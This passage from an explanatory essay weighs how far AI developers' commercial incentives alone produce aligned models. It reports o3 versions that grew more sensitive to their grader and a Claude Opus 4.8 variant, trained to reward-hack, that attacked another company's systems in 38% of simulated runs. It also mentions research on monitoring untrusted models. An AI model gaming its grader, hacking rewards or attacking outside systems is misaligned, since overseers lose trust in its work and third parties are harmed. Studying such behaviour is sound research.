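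Researchers sometimes get partial evidence of how a model behaves when its developer does nothing special about alignment. The versions of o3 that grew more sensitive to their grader came from a run without safety training, and the two versions of Mythos 5 differed in a few alignment tasks. Anthropic also trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. In a simplified simulation, that variant attacked another company's systems in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary models ever did. But its training had encouraged cheating, so the gap probably exaggerates what would happen if a developer merely did nothing special about alignment.

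It is also unclear how much a developer would do for commercial reasons alone. A company that cared only about sales would still want to remove training tasks that reward cheating, because customers dislike code that only appears to work. It would have less reason to teach a model to give up on impossible tasks if that seemed to make the model lazy. Anthropic's choice between the two versions of Mythos 5 is some of the best available evidence about how much commercial incentives achieve on their own. In that case, the incentives favoured the version with less alignment training.

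The safety field's influence is also hard to separate from what companies now do. Shah says that concern about safety was one of Demis Hassabis's reasons for founding DeepMind. The outside research Shah has found most useful there is Redwood Research's work on monitoring models that developers do not trust, and he expects to use similar arguments to show that Google's models are safe to use inside the company. If Google's systems turn out well, people trying to prevent a catastrophe will have helped shape the ordinary work that produced that result.
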